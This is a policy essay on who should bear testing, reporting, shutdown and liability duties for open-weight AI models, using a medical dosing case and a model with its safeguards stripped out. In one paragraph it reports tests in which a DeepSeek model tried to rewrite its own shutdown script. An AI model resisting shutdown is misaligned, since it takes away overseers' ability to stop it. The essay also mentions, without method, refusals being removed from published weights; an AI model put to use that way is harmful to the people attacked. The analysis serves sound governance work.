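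TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) recognises that people may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that nobody can repair every copy. It also criticises closed models, because the company designs the safeguards alone and outsiders struggle to check them. The framework aims to define separate responsibilities for model developers, service providers and users, among others, and gives separate guidance for developing models and for deploying, operating and using AI applications.

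According to Tse and colleagues, the committee asks open-source developers and communities to agree on shared rules, tell people who download a model about its risks and their own security responsibilities, and specify forbidden uses. These requests are realistic because a developer can meet them without knowing who downloads the file, but criminals can ignore the list of forbidden uses.

The framework is not binding law, but 文禹衡, a law professor interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), thinks regulators can use it as a yardstick when supervising companies. A Chinese developer may therefore have good reason to follow it.

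Another official account, 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), describes a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. It also quotes 王志伟, an official at a centre under the internet regulator, as saying that China urgently needs more regular expert testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards. Companies are supposed to build safety into every stage of a product's life, including its withdrawal, but they cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

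### A medical model under five allocations

Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. A medical software firm fine-tunes it to suggest drug doses, a cloud host serves the fine-tuned model, and a hospital uses it with a doctor approving each suggestion. Milligrams and micrograms are mixed up in some of the firm's training records, so the model occasionally suggests a dose that is far too high. A doctor approves one, and a patient is injured.

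The original model exceeds both the EU's systemic-risk threshold and the computing threshold in the American state laws. The medical firm's fine-tuning used far fewer than the roughly 6.7 × 10^25 operations needed to reach the EU's one-third threshold for modifiers. The table leaves out these existing rules and compares what would happen if a law placed all the special AI duties on one kind of party, placed them on nobody, or divided them.

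| Who has the duties | Who tests | Who is audited | Who reports the injury | Who can stop use | Who pays the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | The developer, before the medical version exists | The developer | The developer, if somebody tells it | The hospital or host, but neither has to | The developer |
| Modifier | The medical firm | The medical firm | The medical firm, if the hospital tells it | The hospital or host, but neither has to | The medical firm, as far as it can |
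| Host and deployer | The hospital, with the host checking the version | The host and hospital | The hospital, using the host's logs | The hospital or host, and they must act | The hospital or host |
| Nobody | Anyone who volunteers | Nobody | Anyone who volunteers | The hospital or host, but neither has to | Anyone liable under ordinary law |
| Divided | The developer for catastrophic abilities, the medical firm for doses, the hospital for use on its wards | The developer's release process and the medical firm's tests | The hospital, to the firm, host and regulator | The hospital for its own patients, the host for all customers | The medical firm, hospital or host, according to fault |

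The fifth column shows that the original developer has no switch for turning off the model, so a law can require only the hospital and the host to use theirs. Both switches are needed because the hospital can protect its patients within minutes, while the host can suspend the model at other hospitals that have not noticed the error.

A test by the original developer would probably have missed the problem because the faulty records arrived later. The medical firm could have found it by comparing the model's suggestions with a standard list of safe doses. If only hospitals had to test, 200 of them might each spend $20,000 on the same comparison, or $4 million in total. The firm could do it once for perhaps $100,000. Each hospital would still need to run a smaller test, for example to see whether tired doctors approve suggestions without reading them.

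The divided allocation works best in this case because every party is identifiable, has some money and wants the product to work. The allocation also still requires the original developer to evaluate the model for biological and cyber risks, which a law aimed only at hospitals would not.

### The same model without its safeguards

Suppose an anonymous person removes the original model's refusals and uploads the result, and a criminal uses it to write ransomware that shuts down a hospital's computers. Duties on deployers achieve little in this case because the deployer is the criminal. The table therefore groups repositories with hosts.

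| Who has the duties | Who tests | Who is audited | Who reports the attack | Who can stop use | Who pays the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | The developer, by attacking its own model before release | The developer | The developer, if somebody tells it | The host for rented copies, but it does not have to; nobody for private copies | The developer, even if it was careful |
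| Modifier | Nobody in practice | Nobody in practice | Nobody in practice, except the victim | The host for rented copies, but it does not have to; nobody for private copies | The modifier, if police find them and they have money |
| Repository and host | The host, before serving the derivative | The repository and host | The host, for rented copies | The host must close the account; nobody can stop private copies | The host, for rented copies |
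| Nobody | Anyone who volunteers | Nobody | The victim, if it chooses | The host for rented copies, but it does not have to; nobody for private copies | The criminal, if caught |
| Divided | The developer before release, the host before serving | The developer and host | The host, for rented copies | The host must close the account; nobody can stop private copies | The criminal, or a careless developer or host |

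In this case, the divided allocation improves on the others mainly by combining a test before release with a check by the host. How much the host's check achieves depends on the size of the model. The usual approximation for training computation gives a rough idea. If nearly all the operations went into training on 30 trillion tokens, the number of parameters in use for each token would be:

N ≈ (2 × 10^26) / (6 × 30 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^12

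A criminal could not run a model with more than a trillion active parameters on a laptop, and would probably need expensive hardware or rented access. A duty on hosts would therefore matter more for such a model than for a small one. That duty may become less useful over time, because developers keep finding ways to put similar abilities into smaller models.

If the criminal does have enough hardware, nobody else controls how they use the model. Buytaert holds users responsible for deliberate misuse. That is fair, but it does not stop the attack, and the hospital gets compensation only if the police find the criminal and there is money to recover.

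### A developer that gives up control

A company that keeps its weights private can watch for abuse and close accounts, so on Buytaert's principle it should do both. If it publishes the weights, it can do neither for downloaded copies. If the principle considered only the control a company has when harm occurs, the company could escape both duties for those copies by publishing the weights.

Asking who had control when each choice was made avoids this. A driver who parks on a hill without using the handbrake no longer controls the car once it starts rolling, but did control the brake. Similarly, an original developer should answer for a careless decision to publish the weights, even though it cannot supervise what happens afterwards.

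According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek published a policy on 3 December that requires separate approvals for offering a model online and releasing its weights. About a week earlier, Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails, compared with 12% when filters were active. The 12% figure may support a decision to offer the model online, but it does not support publishing the weights, because nobody can make a downloader keep the filters.

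*Responsibility follows control* accepts that release could be the last moment of meaningful control over a model that made catastrophic harm much easier. Buytaert would let a government block publication only with clear evidence that release would make mass-casualty or comparable harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would substantially reduce the danger instead of moving it to another country or website. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached that level, but he expected one eventually would.

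This test protects useful models from vague fears, but it depends on someone producing the evidence. A developer that tests badly could leave the government without a case for delay, and so benefit from its carelessness. One solution is to let a regulator delay a highly capable model until the developer has completed an adequate worst-case evaluation. The government would then need clear evidence of danger only for a lasting ban.

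### When everyone relies on everyone else

Dividing a duty can easily make each party less careful, as the dispute between Frontier Security and the UK institute over Kimi K3's test environment shows.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose one party, knowing that it alone is responsible, catches 90% of dangerous errors. It misses 10%. Now suppose three parties share the work, each expects the others to be thorough, and each catches only 50%. If their mistakes are independent, the share that all three miss is:

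0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

Three half-hearted checks are worse than one careful check if all three parties rely on the same faulty document, because their mistakes are no longer independent and they could miss up to 50% of the problems.

The opposite problem is paying for the same work several times. If the developer, medical firm, host and hospital each bought the most basic audit that Brundage and colleagues describe, they would spend at least $1.2 million in total, much of it on similar tests of the same model. They could save money by sharing test records and repeating only the tests whose results might have changed. For example, the medical firm has to repeat a refusal test after fine-tuning, but a host that serves an identical file does not.

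### A default duty-bearer

A law can reduce the gaps by naming a default party that owes a duty unless it can show that another identified party has accepted it. The EU's product liability rules already treat distributors similarly.

The original developer is the natural default party to be responsible for testing open weights before release. Making the developer responsible by default for every later version too would repeat a problem in California's vetoed SB 1047, which would have left the developer answerable for almost all derivatives. A better default for a derivative would be whoever modified the model, if they can be identified, and otherwise the first identifiable company that serves the derivative to others. In the medical case, the medical firm would be responsible for checking doses unless the hospital had accepted that task in writing.

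This rule would give hosts a reason to ask who made a derivative and whether anyone had tested it. It might also lead them to reject good models by students and volunteers. A standard, inexpensive comparison with the original model would let hosts accept many of these. The rule would not apply to somebody who downloads an untested derivative and runs it alone.

### Handover documents

A default rule works only if each party can tell what the others have done. The rule could therefore require each party to pass on a short handover document with the weights or service. A safety card would contain much of the needed information, and the handover document would add instructions for the next party. It should identify the exact file, list the tests and their results, and explain which safeguards work only with an outside filter. It should also state which changes require new tests and where to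 report an incident.

In its document, the medical firm could state, for instance, which drugs it tested and that it assumed a doctor would approve every dose. If the hospital removed the doctor's approval, it could no longer rely on the firm's results. After an injury, the document would also help a court see who had ignored which warning.

An open-weight developer does not know who its users are, so its document would have to be public. But an attacker could use a public list of what the developer filtered out of the training data to work out what to put back. The developer could instead name the subjects it filtered out, without naming individual documents, and give details only to an auditor.

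Partnership on AI suggests that hosting services could check whether a model's documentation is complete, in some cases before upload. It concedes that such checks could slow projects that change often and could make a repository look like a publisher rather than a neutral platform. Limiting the checks to highly capable models and their derivatives would reduce both problems. An anonymous uploader could still submit a false document, so a host should confirm any facts it can test directly.

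### Joint liability

Joint liability, as in the EU's product rules, lets a victim claim the full amount from any liable party, which can then recover shares from the others.

Suppose the injured patient is owed $2 million. A court finds the medical firm 60% at fault, the hospital 30% and the host 10%, because the host kept serving the model after another hospital complained. The firm has only $500,000. If each party owed only its own share, the patient would receive:

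$500,000 + $600,000 + $200,000 = $1.3 million

Under joint liability, the patient could collect the full $2 million from the host. The host could recover $600,000 from the hospital and $500,000 from the firm, but would still pay $900,000, four and a half times its share. This protects the patient, but the burden on the host could lead hosts to avoid small medical firms altogether.

A fairer rule would divide the missing $700,000 between the hospital and the host in proportion to their fault. The hospital would then pay $1.125 million in total and the host $375,000. The patient would still be paid in full, and the hospital and the host would both have a reason to check that the firm was insured before using its model.

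Joint liability is much less useful against the anonymous modifier. If the developer tested properly and the criminal used a private copy, there may be no solvent party at fault. The hospital that lost its computers would then need its own insurance or a pooled fund. Tse and colleagues leave open who should be responsible when someone modifies a published model for harmful purposes.
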